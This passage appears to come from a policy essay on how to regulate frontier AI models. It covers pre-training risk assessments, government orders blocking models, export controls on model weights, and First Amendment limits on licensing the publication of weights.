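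On 30 November, Amodei went further with an outline for legislation that includes risk assessments before training or internal use, government power to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Assessing models before internal use would close the gap that the June order leaves.

Unlike the June bar, the California recommendations would require officials to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and to lift the order once the danger passes. Under such a rule, the officials who imposed the June bar would have had to explain why suspending the affected accounts or blocking cyber requests was not enough.

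The UK AI Security Institute has tested many frontier models, but Britain has no statutory powers to access models or stop them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of both powers among the gaps in UK law.

### Licences to export or publish weights

Export controls are an obvious way to keep weights from foreign attackers, but it is unclear whether they cover queries from abroad. When a foreign customer queries Heron, text leaves the country but the weights stay on the server. Khawam notes that the legal basis for treating this as an export is in question. The argument for doing so is that the customer benefits from the model's abilities, including any exploits it writes. However, the developer still controls the model and can close the customer's account, whereas it couldn't cut off access if the weights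 themselves had been exported.

US export rules have traditionally exempted publicly available information. Applied to AI, this exemption could mean that a company needs a licence to sell a foreigner monitored access to a model but not to post the model's weights online, even though posting them is riskier.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models. A licence requirement for the weights has to apply before they are published, but afterwards the government can restrict the chips needed to run the model. Chip restrictions wouldn't stop a criminal gang that needs to run only one copy, but they could limit a state that wanted to run thousands for AI research.

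Requiring a licence to publish weights raises a constitutional problem in the United States, where the First Amendment strongly limits the government's power to require permission to speak. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. Weights are information that researchers publish and study, and a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But people can read source code, while nobody reads billions of weights to learn what the author thinks, so weights may be more like a machine than like speech.

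Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly and go to court to defend a ban, and the court must rule promptly. These protections would make a licence less vulnerable to legal challenge, and they would be worth having for hosted models too. Anthropic's draft bill comes closest to providing them because a judge makes the decision, while the June bar is furthest away because it has no published criteria.

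It is harder to decide both quickly and safely on the release of model weights than on films or hosted models. The House bill lets a developer proceed if reviewers miss their deadline. That risk is tolerable for a hosted model because the developer can still withdraw it, but with published weights, one late review could lead to the permanent release of a dangerous model. A licensing law could instead require the government to ask a court before the deadline if it needs more time, and bar publication of the weights until the court rules.
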